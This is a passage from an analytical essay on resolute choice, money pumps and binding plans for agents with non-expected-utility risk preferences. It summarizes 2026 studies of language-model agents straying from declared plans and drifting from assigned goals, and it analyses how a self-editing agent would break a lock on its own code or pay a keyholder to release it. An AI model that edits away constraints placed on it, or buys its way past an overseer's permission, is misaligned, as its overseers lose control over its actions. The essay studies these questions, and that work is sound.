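One could deny this by saying that the agent's preferences change when it adopts the plan. Under the Revision Approach, which Gustafsson attributes to McClennen, the agent prefers B to A from the moment it decides to wait and take B, so it is not tempted to take A after heads.

Gustafsson thinks this is a concession to money-pump arguments. If an agent has to replace its preferences to escape a loss, he argues, something was wrong with the original ones, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He takes the same view of the finding that people do not let others pump them for money repeatedly. He suggests that people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the lesson of the arguments.

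Resolute choice requires only one new preference, for B over A after heads in this tree. The agent can still take $30 over the coin flip everywhere else and rank whole lotteries with r(p) = p². If it maximized expected utility instead, it would have to choose the same option in both problems, and one of those choices would be worse by its original preferences. The sure loss comes from combining the agent's preferences over lotteries with its habit of ranking A and B again after heads as if there had never been a C. Gustafsson takes separability to be a requirement of rationality, so he accepts the habit and blames the preferences, while McClennen does the opposite. The sure loss alone is not enough to decide between them.

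Gustafsson's other objection is that the original tree may leave out an option. Declining the lock while revising one's preferences is different from declining it and leaving them alone, so if the agent has both options, the tree should show both. He adds that the extra option could have a drawback that makes it unattractive. The objection seems right for a program, because changing a stored ranking is an operation that the program either can or cannot perform. It may seem pedantic for a person, since people do not experience a change of heart as a separate move.

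### Caring about the plan itself

McClennen also suggested that the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but it keeps to its plans because of a second-order preference about what kind of chooser to be. After heads, it would still prefer A, but it would care more about being an agent that keeps to its plans.

No fixed strength for this preference works in general. In the two-coin tree, a preference for steadfastness worth anything over $5 is enough. If A paid $40, the best plan would still be B on heads, by 56.25 to 55, but after heads A would be ahead by $15, so the preference would have to be worth more than that. With every sum a thousand times larger, it would have to be worth more than $15,000. To work in general, steadfastness would have to outrank money altogether, and then the agent would keep to a plan however much it lost by doing so.

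Gustafsson, following the philosopher Katie Steele, raises the more basic objection that the axioms of expected utility apply to an agent's preferences all things considered. On this view, if the agent cares about honouring its plans, that concern belongs in those preferences from the start, and talk of second-order preferences adds nothing.

The Fine-Grained Approach, which he finds in Machina and in McClennen's later work, applies this advice by including how the agent reached an outcome in the outcome itself. After heads, the agent compares "$30, having dropped the plan" with "the coin flip, having kept to the plan". It can prefer the coin flip without violating any axiom, because neither option appears in the bare choice between A and B.

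Gustafsson objects that whatever reasons the agent had for the plan no longer apply at the later point, and that having once decided to do something is no reason to do it. John Broome made the same criticism in his review of McClennen's book. Gustafsson adds that, leaving aside the fact of having adopted the plan, the agent preferred to deviate even when it adopted the plan. That is true in his own example, where the preferences are cyclic, but not in the two-coin example. Before the toss, this agent preferred taking B on heads to taking A on heads by $8.75, and that comparison does not depend on any plan.

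McClennen also considered an agent that simply hates being pumped. Gustafsson's answer is a piece of backward induction, and it works well in the two-coin tree:

1. Suppose the agent has declined the lock and the coin has landed heads. Nobody can pump it any more, so its dislike of being pumped has nothing to act on.
2. It therefore ranks A and B as it always did and takes A.
3. At the start it foresees this. The free plan with B is out of reach, and it can pay $5 for a lottery worth 51.25 or wait for one worth 47.50.
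4. If its dislike of paying wins, it waits and ends up with the worse lottery of the two.

An agent that dislikes being cheated avoids the fee but still does not get the plan it wanted. A preference for keeping plans would do better here, because it would still give the agent a reason to follow the plan after heads.

Redescribing outcomes raises a wider problem. In *On The Independence Axiom* (LessWrong, 2026), Ihor Kendiukhov points out that anyone can use it to explain away any violation of independence. If a person shows Allais's pattern, one can say that getting nothing after passing up a sure million is a worse outcome than getting nothing when nothing was likely anyway. With enough detail in the outcomes, no behaviour could violate the axiom. Gustafsson sees the same danger and, like Broome, deals with it by limiting what an agent may rationally care about. His limit lets the mother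 care about fairness but does not let a gambler care about yesterday's plan.

Disappointment lies between those two. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who commented on Kendiukhov's post, thinks that disappointment can make Allais's pattern rational, and that the pattern then doesn't violate independence. Another commenter proposed testing this by giving the money to a charity and never telling the person choosing how much it received. Nobody in the thread knew of such a study. One participant guessed that he would still choose Allais's pattern, but later said he would not if the sums were $10 and $50 for a friend. With an artificial agent, the builder can check whether disappointment is part of the outcomes. If the agent's utility depends only on dollars, it isn't, and the agent's violations of independence are real.

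The last of the five versions, the Conservative Approach, comes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. After heads the agent prefers A, so it still takes A, and the approach does not help an agent that violates independence. It would matter if A paid exactly $25, which would make the agent indifferent after heads, or if the agent could not compare the two options. The approach therefore helps agents with incomplete preferences and blocks one of Gustafsson's arguments for completeness. Even in these cases, Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in dropping a plan that one does not prefer to keep.

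### The 2026 exchange and ergodicity economics

Thornley put much of this as a dilemma in his comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, where Kendiukhov had recommended resolute choice without answering Gustafsson. Either the resolute agent acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or it changes them, which does not defend the preferences it began with. Thornley also objected that rank-dependent utility and prospect theory are not evidence against independence as a norm, since their inventors meant them to describe how people behave (he exempts Buchak). He also noted that sophisticated agents can be money-pumped, on the usual definition. Kendiukhov accepted this last point in a note added to the post, and now treats sophisticated choice as exploitable and resolute choice as immune.

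He kept his position on the dilemma and defended it with ergodicity economics, a programme that the physicist Ole Peters leads. Take a repeated game in which a fair coin raises the player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps playing sees heads and tails about equally often, and one of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. According to ergodicity economics, the player should maximize the growth of their own wealth over time. When gains compound, as in this game, this amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and the player should stake a quarter of their wealth each round, which gives growth of about 0.6% a round. When gains add up instead, the player should maximize the expected sum.

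According to Kendiukhov, an agent of this kind avoids the dilemma because it always prefers the strategy that makes its whole trajectory grow fastest. It never acts against that preference or changes it.

Several commenters doubted that such an agent violates independence. One argued that an expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence by construction, would make the same choices. Kendiukhov replied that the two differ when gains add rather than compound, because the logarithmic agent stays cautious while ergodicity economics prescribes indifference to risk. The commenter countered that if the bets are small compared with the player's wealth, the logarithmic agent is nearly indifferent to risk too. If they are large, indifference to risk invites ruin, and the logarithmic agent does better as measured by growth over time. Another commenter thought that the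 theory violates completeness instead, because no single transformation suits both a compounding lottery and an additive one. Kendiukhov answered that a different transformation should be applied to each.

A further objection is that sticking to a plan does not show that an agent is resolute, since every dynamically consistent agent does so, including every expected-utility agent. To show that the growth-maximizer is resolute, Kendiukhov would need a case in which the agent keeps to its plan even though it would abandon the plan if it chose afresh midway. His closest example is a pair of mixtures that share a component C. If C is a compounding process, he says, the whole mixture counts as compounding, so the agent uses logarithms and prefers A. If C is additive, the agent uses plain sums and prefers B. That would violate independence, but the example stops before the coin lands. Once the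 coin rules out C, the agent can work out its transformation afresh from A and B alone, and then it may abandon its plan. If it instead keeps the transformation it derived with C included, it ignores separability and faces Thornley's dilemma again.

The two-coin tree is a simpler example of the same point. Its prizes are sums of money added to the agent's wealth, so an agent following ergodicity economics values gambles over them by their average payoff. The agent takes B both after heads and when choosing between A and B alone. It behaves exactly like the risk-neutral successor that the original agent had reason not to become.

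One commenter asked whether, in a free market full of AI agents, those that obey independence would gain control of more resources over time. The reply was that it depends on how one measures. Agents that maximize expected resources will do best by that measure, but other measures can give very different results. In the coin game, a player who stakes everything each round has the highest expected wealth but almost certainly ends up with next to nothing.

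### Choosing one policy and never re-evaluating

A more promising reply to the dilemma began with cases in which people are copied. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, considered uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, rather than about what the world is like. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and the two of you wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. The first gives whoever presses it vaccine A, the second gives vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you both press the third.

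This reasoning is hard to fit into expected utility, which values the result in each room separately and then averages. Getting vaccine A has no fixed value in your room, because you would want whichever vaccine your copy did not get. Dai observed that independence seems plausible for ordinary uncertainty because only one possible world is actual, and what happens in the others should not matter. That reason does not apply here, because both rooms are actual.

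In the comments Vladimir Nesov extended the point to uncertainty of every kind. An agent should choose one whole strategy, he argued, with its individual actions as components. Dai has since written, under *On The Independence Axiom*, that this discussion fed into updateless decision theory, which he set out two months later. An updateless agent makes what Armstrong calls an "ultra choice": it chooses one policy for everything it might observe. When it then observes something, it looks up its instruction and does not ask again what would be best. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which comes from the same circle, also has the agent choose as if it were settling the output of its own algorithm, but in its original form it still narrowed its attention to the worlds that fit its observations.)

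The case that most divided the commenters was counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On one side it asks you for $100. On the other it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but one commenter would keep the $100, arguing that the game is over by the time the predictor asks. Even an agent that maximizes expected dollars faces this conflict between the best plan and the best choice in the moment, so attitudes to risk don't cause it. It arises because what the agent would do on one side of the coin determines what it gets on the other. In the two-coin tree, tails pays $100 whatever the agent would do on heads, and the case for B comes entirely from r.

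In a 2022 comment reproduced in *On The Independence Axiom*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility that he knows of assumes an agent stops caring about a possible world once an observation has ruled it out. He thinks this is a mistake, and that the discovery of updatelessness should have led decision theorists to conclude that utility theory is wrong.

This goes too far, because an updateless agent can satisfy independence when it ranks its policies. A commenter under the post says so, and Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility, *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility*, relies on such an agent. She imagines a genie that surveys every complete plan at once and picks the best, and argues that independence holds for it. She says that if one result of an experiment would make an option more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive,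 you should already find it more attractive. With the two coins, learning "heads" makes the plan with A look better by $5, and learning "tails" leaves the plans level. By this argument, the agent should prefer the plan with A before the toss, but with r(p) = p² it prefers the plan with B by $8.75.

Learning "heads" does not make the plan with A look better to an updateless agent with this r, because the agent does not re-evaluate its plans. The charge that it acts against its preference also fails, because it has preferences over policies and no separate ranking of A and B after heads. This answers the charge, as Gustafsson and Thornley put it, better than any of the five approaches does.

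It leaves the agent with the job of saying when the start was. A commenter on the 2026 post disliked resolute choice for this reason. It needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy, which is easy to find in a toy problem that begins when the game begins and hard to find elsewhere. The moment makes a difference. Suppose that the two-coin tree is itself one side of an earlier fair coin, whose other side pays $30 and ends the game. Seen from before the earlier coin, the two plans look like this:

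| Plan | Possible results | REU |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads | $30 with probability ¾, $100 with probability ¼ | 30 + 0.0625 × 70 ≈ 34.38 |
| B on heads | $0 with probability ⅛, $30 with probability ½, $100 with probability ⅜ | 0.7656 × 30 + 0.1406 × 70 ≈ 32.81 |

An agent that chose its policy before the earlier coin flip takes A on heads, while an agent with the same u, r and options that chose just after the flip takes B. An expected-utility agent never has this problem, because a branch that both plans share adds the same amount to each and drops out of the comparison. Garrabrant's view suggests choosing the policy from the standpoint the agent had before it observed anything. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the choice between $30 and a coin flip depend on every risk the agent has ever run.

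So the reply moves the difficulty from the choice after heads to the authority of an earlier point of view. That may be no improvement for a philosopher, but a builder can accept it more easily, because somebody has to decide anyway when the program fixes its policy. Fixing a policy does not ensure that the program follows it, however. After heads, the program can run the same function it used to value the plans before the toss, and the function will return 30 for A and 25 for B. Whether the program then takes A depends on whether its code acts on that comparison.

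## Binding a plan in code: what it removes and who can undo it

The simplest way to stop a program acting on the comparison between A and B is to leave the comparison out. These are two versions of the code that runs once the first coin has landed heads:

```
re-deciding agent:   if heads, take whichever of A and B has the higher REU
agent with a plan:   if heads, take B
```

The second line is a kind of lock, but anyone who can edit it can restore the first line. Other locks depend less on the program's code staying unchanged.

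### Kinds of lock

| Lock | What it changes | What would undo it | Risk preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | After heads, the program looks up "B" and compares nothing | An edit to the plan, or another routine that compares A with B again | Unchanged, but idle in this tree |
| Deleted option | After heads, the program has no way to ask for A | A backup or update that restores the option, or another route to the same $30 | Unchanged: the agent still ranks A above B |
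| Key held by someone else | Taking A requires another party's permission | That party's consent | Unchanged |
| Single-purpose successor | A new program that contains only the plan acts in the agent's place | The original program, if it can still stop the successor | Unchanged in the original; the successor has none |
| Forfeit | Taking A costs the agent a deposit | A refund, or a temptation larger than the deposit | Unchanged: A is still open, but no longer worth taking |

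Deleting option A may not be enough to keep the agent holding B. In the two-fee scheme, the exploiter's second offer was to swap B for A, and an agent that cannot choose A directly may still be able to sell B. If someone offers it $29 for its coin flip after heads, it will sell, because it values the flip at $25. So the lock has to cover every way of getting rid of B. For a program that can make payments and sign contracts, that could mean suspending those powers until the second coin lands.

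Anyone who holds a key that can undo the binding needs a reason to refuse the agent. After heads, the agent would pay up to $5 for permission to take A, and a keyholder that cares only about money would accept. A permission system that takes no requests after the first toss avoids this.

The single-purpose successor has only one job, unlike the expected-utility successor that Omohundro and Armstrong expect. It takes B on heads, and after the second coin the original agent moves on to its next problem with r(p) = p² unchanged. Until then, the original must be unable to interfere, because after heads it would prefer A.

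A forfeit works only if it is large enough. After heads, the agent compares A, which pays $30 minus the deposit, with B, a flip worth $25 to it. A deposit above $5 makes it choose B, so it never loses the deposit. With a deposit of $3, it still takes A and gets $27 on heads instead of $30. At the start, this prospect is worth 45.25, less than the 47.50 it would be worth with no forfeit.

### Can a plan take away an ability?

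Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice, and only one of them, the Constraint Approach, involves binding. On this approach, an agent that adopts a plan can no longer deviate from it. He first objects that people can still depart from a plan after making it, even if they don't, as anyone who has made plans knows from experience.

Whether a program is still able to take A after adopting a plan to take B depends on what adopting the plan consists of and on what "able" means. The unbound agent's code always returns A after heads, so in one sense it is no more able to take B than the bound agent is to take A. A more useful test is whether a request for A would succeed if the program sent one. If it would, the option exists, however reliably the code avoids it.

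By this test, Gustafsson is right about the stored plan. It leaves A available, so the agent is a resolute agent written in code. He is also right about the forfeit, but there the ability to choose A does no harm because the agent no longer prefers to use it. His objection fails if A has been deleted or someone else holds the key, because a request for A would then get no answer or be refused.

Gustafsson's second objection, which he also makes to revising preferences, is that binding a plan is itself an option and belongs in the decision tree. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and his decision tree should include both options.

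A program that can write its own lock has three options at the start of the two-coin tree. Its own free lock is worth 56.25, the lock on sale for $5 is worth 51.25, and waiting without a lock is worth 47.50, so the agent writes its own lock and pays nothing. But as Gustafsson would point out, it still pays $5 in the tree without the free lock.

Here too he allows that the extra option might cost something. If the agent's own lock cost $10, using it would be worth 46.25, less than waiting, and the agent would buy the $5 lock as before. So an exploiter can charge no more than the price of the agent's own lock.

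Whether this counts against binding depends on the question. Gustafsson asks whether the unbound preferences are rational. On his premise of preferential invulnerability, they are irrational if there is one possible tree in which the agent has no cheap way to bind itself, and such a tree remains possible even though self-editing programs exist. Omohundro and Armstrong predict what an agent with those preferences would do, which depends on the tree the agent is in. A program that can edit its own weighting function can therefore be irrational by Gustafsson's standard and still have no reason to become an expected-utility maximizer.

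### Expected-utility agents that need a lock

Agents that satisfy independence can also need to bind themselves to a plan. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes agents that maximize expected utility and still do badly because they cannot bind themselves.

In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she makes every decision within an hour. She may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better to take any given one. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and still gains from the extra piece. So she takes them all. In *Binding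 and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the pieces values of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and expulsion a value of −10, which leaves Eve nine units worse off than if she had refused everything.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to eating the first million pieces and no others. An ordinary plan to do the same would not help, because once she has eaten the millionth piece, the next one is still worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. They do not count this against her or against decision theory, because agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They think a rational agent should welcome the ability to self-bind. One way they mention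 is to make a plan and cause oneself to become someone who follows it unreflectively, which is close to what a program does when it runs a stored plan.

Binding had long been familiar as a remedy for people who expect their values to change, such as Ulysses before the Sirens. Eve's values don't change, and neither do the u and r of the agent with the two coins. But Arntzenius and colleagues draw their lesson about binding from infinite sequences of offers, whereas the two-coin tree is finite, with one choice after heads. An expected-utility agent does not need to bind itself in a finite tree, while the two-coin agent does.

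To defend expected utility against infinite cases, Gustafsson considers a series in which each offer adds money and the agent can keep its winnings by declining the next one. An agent that accepts every offer must return everything and pay extra. He argues that if rationality required accepting every later offer, the agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. This proof does not help Eve because it assumes that a refusal ends the series. Satan can still offer her the second piece after she refuses the first.

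### Does being unable to bind excuse the loss?

Someone could use the same defence for the agent with r(p) = p². It pays $5 only when it has no free lock, so perhaps its circumstances are at fault. Meacham's Binding Principle is the general claim that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the theory gives that result only for agents that cannot bind themselves.

He first asks whether binding is extra willpower, which makes an agent always carry out its plans, or an extra set of options. For any decision tree he defines a "binding closure", which adds to every choice point one binding act for each complete strategy. Each act leads straight to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. He also allows partial binding acts, which remove some branches from the original tree by fixing some later choices, and leave the rest open. Deleting A after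 heads is one such act. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because an agent that used willpower to act against its decision theory would no longer be following that theory.

Meacham rejects the principle. If Eve would be fine when she could bind herself, that shows only that she would be fine in a different situation, and it does not improve the advice she gets in this one. He compares the principle to a reply some philosophers make to an older case, in which Death has an appointment with a man in either Damascus or Aleppo and has predicted which city he will choose. Whichever city the man leans towards, causal decision theory favours the other. The reply is that the problem goes away if he can let a random device decide. But a device that Death cannot predict also gives the man a 50% chance of survival, where before he had almost none, so adding it changes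 the case. Meacham notes that being omniscient would be good too, but nobody ignores a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient for that reason.

He accepts a weaker claim, that a bad result is no fault in a theory if every theory would give it to agents that cannot bind themselves. This does not excuse the standard theory in Eve's case, because his "cohesive" rule avoids the result. The rule ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and utilities, and the agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. This requires no willpower or earlier commitment, and it allows Eve to stop at some finite number of pieces.

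The weaker claim does not help the agent with the two coins either, since an expected-utility agent in the same tree loses nothing and needs no lock. So Meacham's argument supports Gustafsson on whether the unbound preferences are rational. But it does not show that r in particular is at fault, because a cohesive rule that ranked strategies by REU would also take B after heads without paying, much as an updateless agent does.

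Meacham admits that his cohesive rule can give odd advice, as with an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the rule recommends going, even though she will probably drink. The rule assumes that she will follow the strategy, but she believes that she won't. A program that runs a stored plan but could later edit it may have the same problem.

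### The key after heads

Before the toss, the agent prefers that the lock hold. After tails it is indifferent, and after heads it prefers to remove the lock, by a margin of $5. If it can edit its own code at no cost and re-evaluates its options after heads, it will remove the lock and take A, so writing the lock achieves nothing.

A lock that costs less than $5 to break is worse than no lock. If breaking it costs c, the agent breaks it after heads and is left with $30 − c, so at the start the prospect is worth 47.50 − 0.75c.

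| Cost of breaking the lock | After heads | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Breaks it, keeps $30 | 47.50 |
| $3 | Breaks it, keeps $27 | 45.25 |
| $4.99 | Breaks it, keeps $25.01 | 43.76 |
| Anything over $5 | Leaves it, takes B | 56.25 |

The value falls as the lock gets stronger and then jumps by about $12.50 at the point where breaking it stops being worthwhile. A builder who makes self-editing a little inconvenient, hoping that will be enough, may end up with a value among the lowest in the table.

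Whether the agent would break the lock also depends on how it evaluates edits to its own code. Such an edit is an action in the decision tree, so a complete plan must cover it. Here, the plan is to take B and make no edits until the second coin lands. If the program follows that plan for edits as well as bets, it never evaluates whether an edit would be an improvement. If it follows the plan only for bets and considers each edit on its merits, it will break the lock after heads.

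The alternative is to give the decision about edits to something whose valuation does not change when the coin lands. This could be a frozen copy of the agent from before the toss that judges every proposed edit by the whole lottery. It would refuse to restore A, because it would value the lottery at 47.50 with that edit and 56.25 without it. But the agent must also be unable to edit the copy, or whatever protects the copy, and so on, until the protection rests on something the agent cannot change after heads, such as memory it can read but not write, or another party's server.

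If an agent binds itself to a plan, someone or something has to keep the binding from being undone until the end of the decision tree. Rewriting the agent's risk preferences requires no such protection in this tree, because the risk-neutral successor prefers B after heads anyway.

A lock can also fail by accident. For Eve, any chance of failure is fatal. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if she refuses the pieces but has even one chance in ten million of lapsing at each, independently of the rest, she will almost certainly end up taking infinitely many. The two-coin tree is more forgiving. If the lock fails with probability q after heads, and the agent then takes A at no extra cost, the plan is worth

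56.25 − 15q + 6.25q²

A lock that fails one time in a hundred is worth about 56.10, and one that fails one time in ten is worth 54.81. Even a very unreliable lock is better than none, as long as it is free and its failures do not depend on what anyone would gain from them.

### Whether current agents keep to written plans

Many AI agents today are language models running in a loop, and their plan is often just text in the prompt. The model reads the plan at each step but may not follow it. Two studies from 2026 measure how often models follow such plans.

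In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write plans for tasks from four benchmarks: household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), and website tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web). In one condition, the model then worked step by step with its plan in the prompt. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the model carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between.

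On WebArena the models kept between 42% and 68% of their plans. On the other three benchmarks, the summary gives 22–45%, but the detailed results go down to 12%, for Gemma on software bugs. The models kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. This is partly because a longer plan has more steps at which to fail. If every step carried the same risk, DeepSeek's rate would fall from 37% to about 24% on plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21% it scored. Gemma's would fall from 50% to about 36%, but it scored 5%.

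These figures are rough. When Oota and colleagues compared the checker with two human annotators on 100 ALFWorld runs, agreement was weak (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two humans agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35, so apparently it is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

In another condition, ordinary code controlled the order of work and called the model for each step. Oota and colleagues did not score these runs for plan-keeping, because the code enforces the order. Their headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% of ALFWorld tasks solved, comes from a version that carries out several candidate plans and picks the best result, so it gets more attempts. The version closest to a binding plan writes one complete plan and follows it without replanning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the plan in the prompt,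 then with a fixed plan that code enforces.

| Tasks | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0, then 55.6 | 54.0, then 55.0 | 15.3, then 51.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0, then 37.2 | 22.3, then 30.3 | 12.6, then 24.7 |
| WebArena | 47.2, then 37.2 | 33.8, then 36.4 | 30.4, then 29.0 |
| Mind2Web | 3.8, then 4.8 | 3.6, then 3.6 | 4.3, then 14.7 |

The fixed plan usually helped, and it helped the weakest planner, Gemma, most. It lowered DeepSeek's score on WebArena by ten points. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of enforcement, because the models could choose other kinds of plan when the plan was only in the prompt. Enforcing the order of the steps also did not guarantee that the agent finished them. On ALFWorld, agents with a fixed plan completed every step in only 54–73% of tasks before they ran out of their allowance.

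In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that the agent did not write. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. In other runs, they removed the plan, dropped, added or reordered steps, or repeated the plan every five steps. Their compliance score combines three measures: whether the agent performed every phase, kept the phases in order, and stayed within the plan. Their labels are much more reliable than those of the other study, as the automatic labels and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on 320 sampled actions.

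Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, mainly on easier problems, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. With the reminders, DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the other models followed it about as well as before. All four fixed more bugs. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder benchmark whose answers the models were less likely to have seen in training.

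Some of the apparent plan-following was habit. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the standard workflow when they had no plan. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, both models still performed it in some runs, though less consistently than with no plan. Devstral-small also kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when it was told to patch first.

None of the seven models in the two studies was among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may do better. There is some evidence of this, but it concerns goals, not plans. *Technical Report* (2025), which studied goal drift in language-model agents over runs of more than 100,000 tokens (units of text), found that all the agents it tested drifted further from their assigned goal when the task required long-term adaptation and something in it pushed against the goal. In the stock-trading simulation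 of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents held firmly to the goal of maximizing a fund's profits under such pressure. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

The agents in these studies mostly strayed because they lost track of an instruction, fell back on a habit or found a better way to do the task. The agent with the two coins would instead stray because it prefers A after heads. Repeating the plan every five steps might help an agent that forgets, but this one remembers its plan. Code that does not offer it A after heads would keep it to B.

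## When a commitment is worth its price

Code that holds the agent to B costs something to write and run, and a lock from someone else costs whatever the seller asks. The agent gains from a lock whenever

price < (value of the best plan) − (value of the plan it would carry out without a lock)

In the two-coin tree the right-hand side is 56.25 − 47.50, so the agent should pay up to $8.75. This subtraction works because utility equals dollars here, and a fee the agent pays in every outcome lowers a plan's value by exactly the amount of the fee. An agent with a curved utility function has to subtract the price from every outcome before comparing the two values.

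### How much there is to gain

The lock's $8.75 value depends on what tails pays and on how likely heads is. If C is $65 or less, the lock is worth nothing because the agent would carry out its best plan without one. Between $65 and $100, each extra dollar of C adds 25 cents to the lock's value. Above $100, the value stays at $8.75 because both plans then give the same chance of the same top prize.

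If C stays at $100 and heads has probability h, the plan with B is worth 100(1 − h/2)² and the plan with A is worth 30 + 70(1 − h)². The difference is 40h − 45h².

| Chance of heads | Most the agent should pay for a lock |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0.40 |
| 10% | $3.55 |
| 50% | $8.75 |
| 80% | $3.20 |
| 90% | nothing |

At 90%, the agent prefers the plan with A from the start. When the choice is unlikely to arise, a lock against it is worth roughly 40 cents per percentage point of probability, so a lock that costs a dollar isn't worth buying if that probability is 1%.

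Economists compare the same two values when they study people whose plans change over time. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) follows Strotz in separating a pre-commitment strategy, which the planner fixes at the start, from a sophisticated one. With logarithmic utility the two strategies coincide, so a lock would be worth nothing. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), agents give too much weight to immediate costs. A sophisticated agent never starts a task that it will abandon halfway, but in some problems it collects only an exponentially small fraction of the best reward, so there it should be willing to give up nearly the whole reward for a lock. The same rule for buying a lock applies, although the agent's plans change because of impatience rather than its attitude to risk.

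### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose the agent can write its own lock for k dollars, and an exploiter offers one for f dollars. The agent takes the cheaper lock if it costs less than $8.75.

| Own lock (k) | Exploiter's lock (f) | What the agent does | Value at the start | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | Writes its own | 56.25 | none |
| $0.01 | $5 | Writes its own | 56.24 | $0.01 |
| $2 | $5 | Writes its own | 54.25 | $2 |
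| $10 | $5 | Buys the exploiter's | 51.25 | $5 |
| $10 | $12 | Buys neither, takes A on heads | 47.50 | none |

So nobody can extract more than k from the agent, and an agent with a one-cent lock can lose at most one cent in this tree. In the last row, nobody takes anything from the agent and it has no sure loss, but by its own valuation it does worse there than in any other row. An agent that cared only about avoiding sure losses would refuse every lock and end up in that row.

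A lock also settles the matter, while an exploiter's promise to make no more offers may not. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent pays the exploiter to go away. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a different pump, for circular preferences, that works on agents with foresight because the exploiter keeps making offers. Suppose the two-coin agent knows its exploiter will come back four times before the toss and ask for $1 each time. Paying every time is worth 52.25, which is still more than 47.50, so the agent pays $4 in total. A $3 lock would be cheaper and would make the later visits pointless.

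### Cheap and free

A resolute agent gets the full 56.25. An agent that pays k dollars for a lock gets k dollars less on every path. This is a sure loss whether k is one cent or five dollars, even if the money went on processor time and no exploiter received it. Gustafsson says he uses money only to fit the picture of exploitation, and that what matters is ending up with something certainly inferior in a respect the agent cares about.

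A builder concerned with how much the agent will lose can stop worrying once k is a cent. But a cent is still enough for the argument against the agent's preferences, which requires only one case where the agent pays for something another plan would have given it for nothing.

An agent's own utility function determines what counts as a loss to it. Gustafsson also notes that throwing money away isn't irrational for someone who doesn't prefer having more of it. If an agent's utility depends on dollars and its owner pays for the computer, a lock that takes a few milliseconds of processing leaves every outcome as good for the agent as before. Gustafsson considers a related escape, in which an agent cares only about money in whole coins, so there is no smaller fee it could pay. He replies that the exploiter can make the fee a small chance of losing a coin. That works against an agent with no lock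 of its own, but an agent whose lock uses up nothing it cares about will decline even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a coin.

People sometimes bind themselves without paying. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reports growing evidence that people want ways to bind themselves to their plans and that these change their behavior. It distinguishes hard commitments, which carry actual penalties, from soft ones, which carry only psychological penalties. A person may keep a promise to himself because breaking it would feel bad. A program whose utility is dollars loses nothing by breaking such a promise, so the promise doesn't bind it.

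### Attaching a cost to binding

Gustafsson can answer those who think binding defeats money pumps by adding binding to the decision tree as an option with a cost. The cost is allowed because being bound to a plan need not have the same result as carrying it out. If the cost is high enough, the agent does not bind itself, so it effectively faces the original scheme and pays the exploiter. For an agent that would revise its preferences instead, the same argument requires that the cost of revising look too high to the agent before it revises.

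In the two-coin tree, the cost of binding is high enough if it exceeds the exploiter's fee. If binding costs two cents, an exploiter who asks for one cent gets it. The reply therefore restores the sure loss at any positive cost of binding, but the loss can never exceed that cost.

This is enough for Gustafsson's argument, because his premise of preferential invulnerability needs only one possible decision tree in which the agent must pay to bind itself. Anyone defending the preferences has to reject either that premise or separability.

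### Who could charge the toll?

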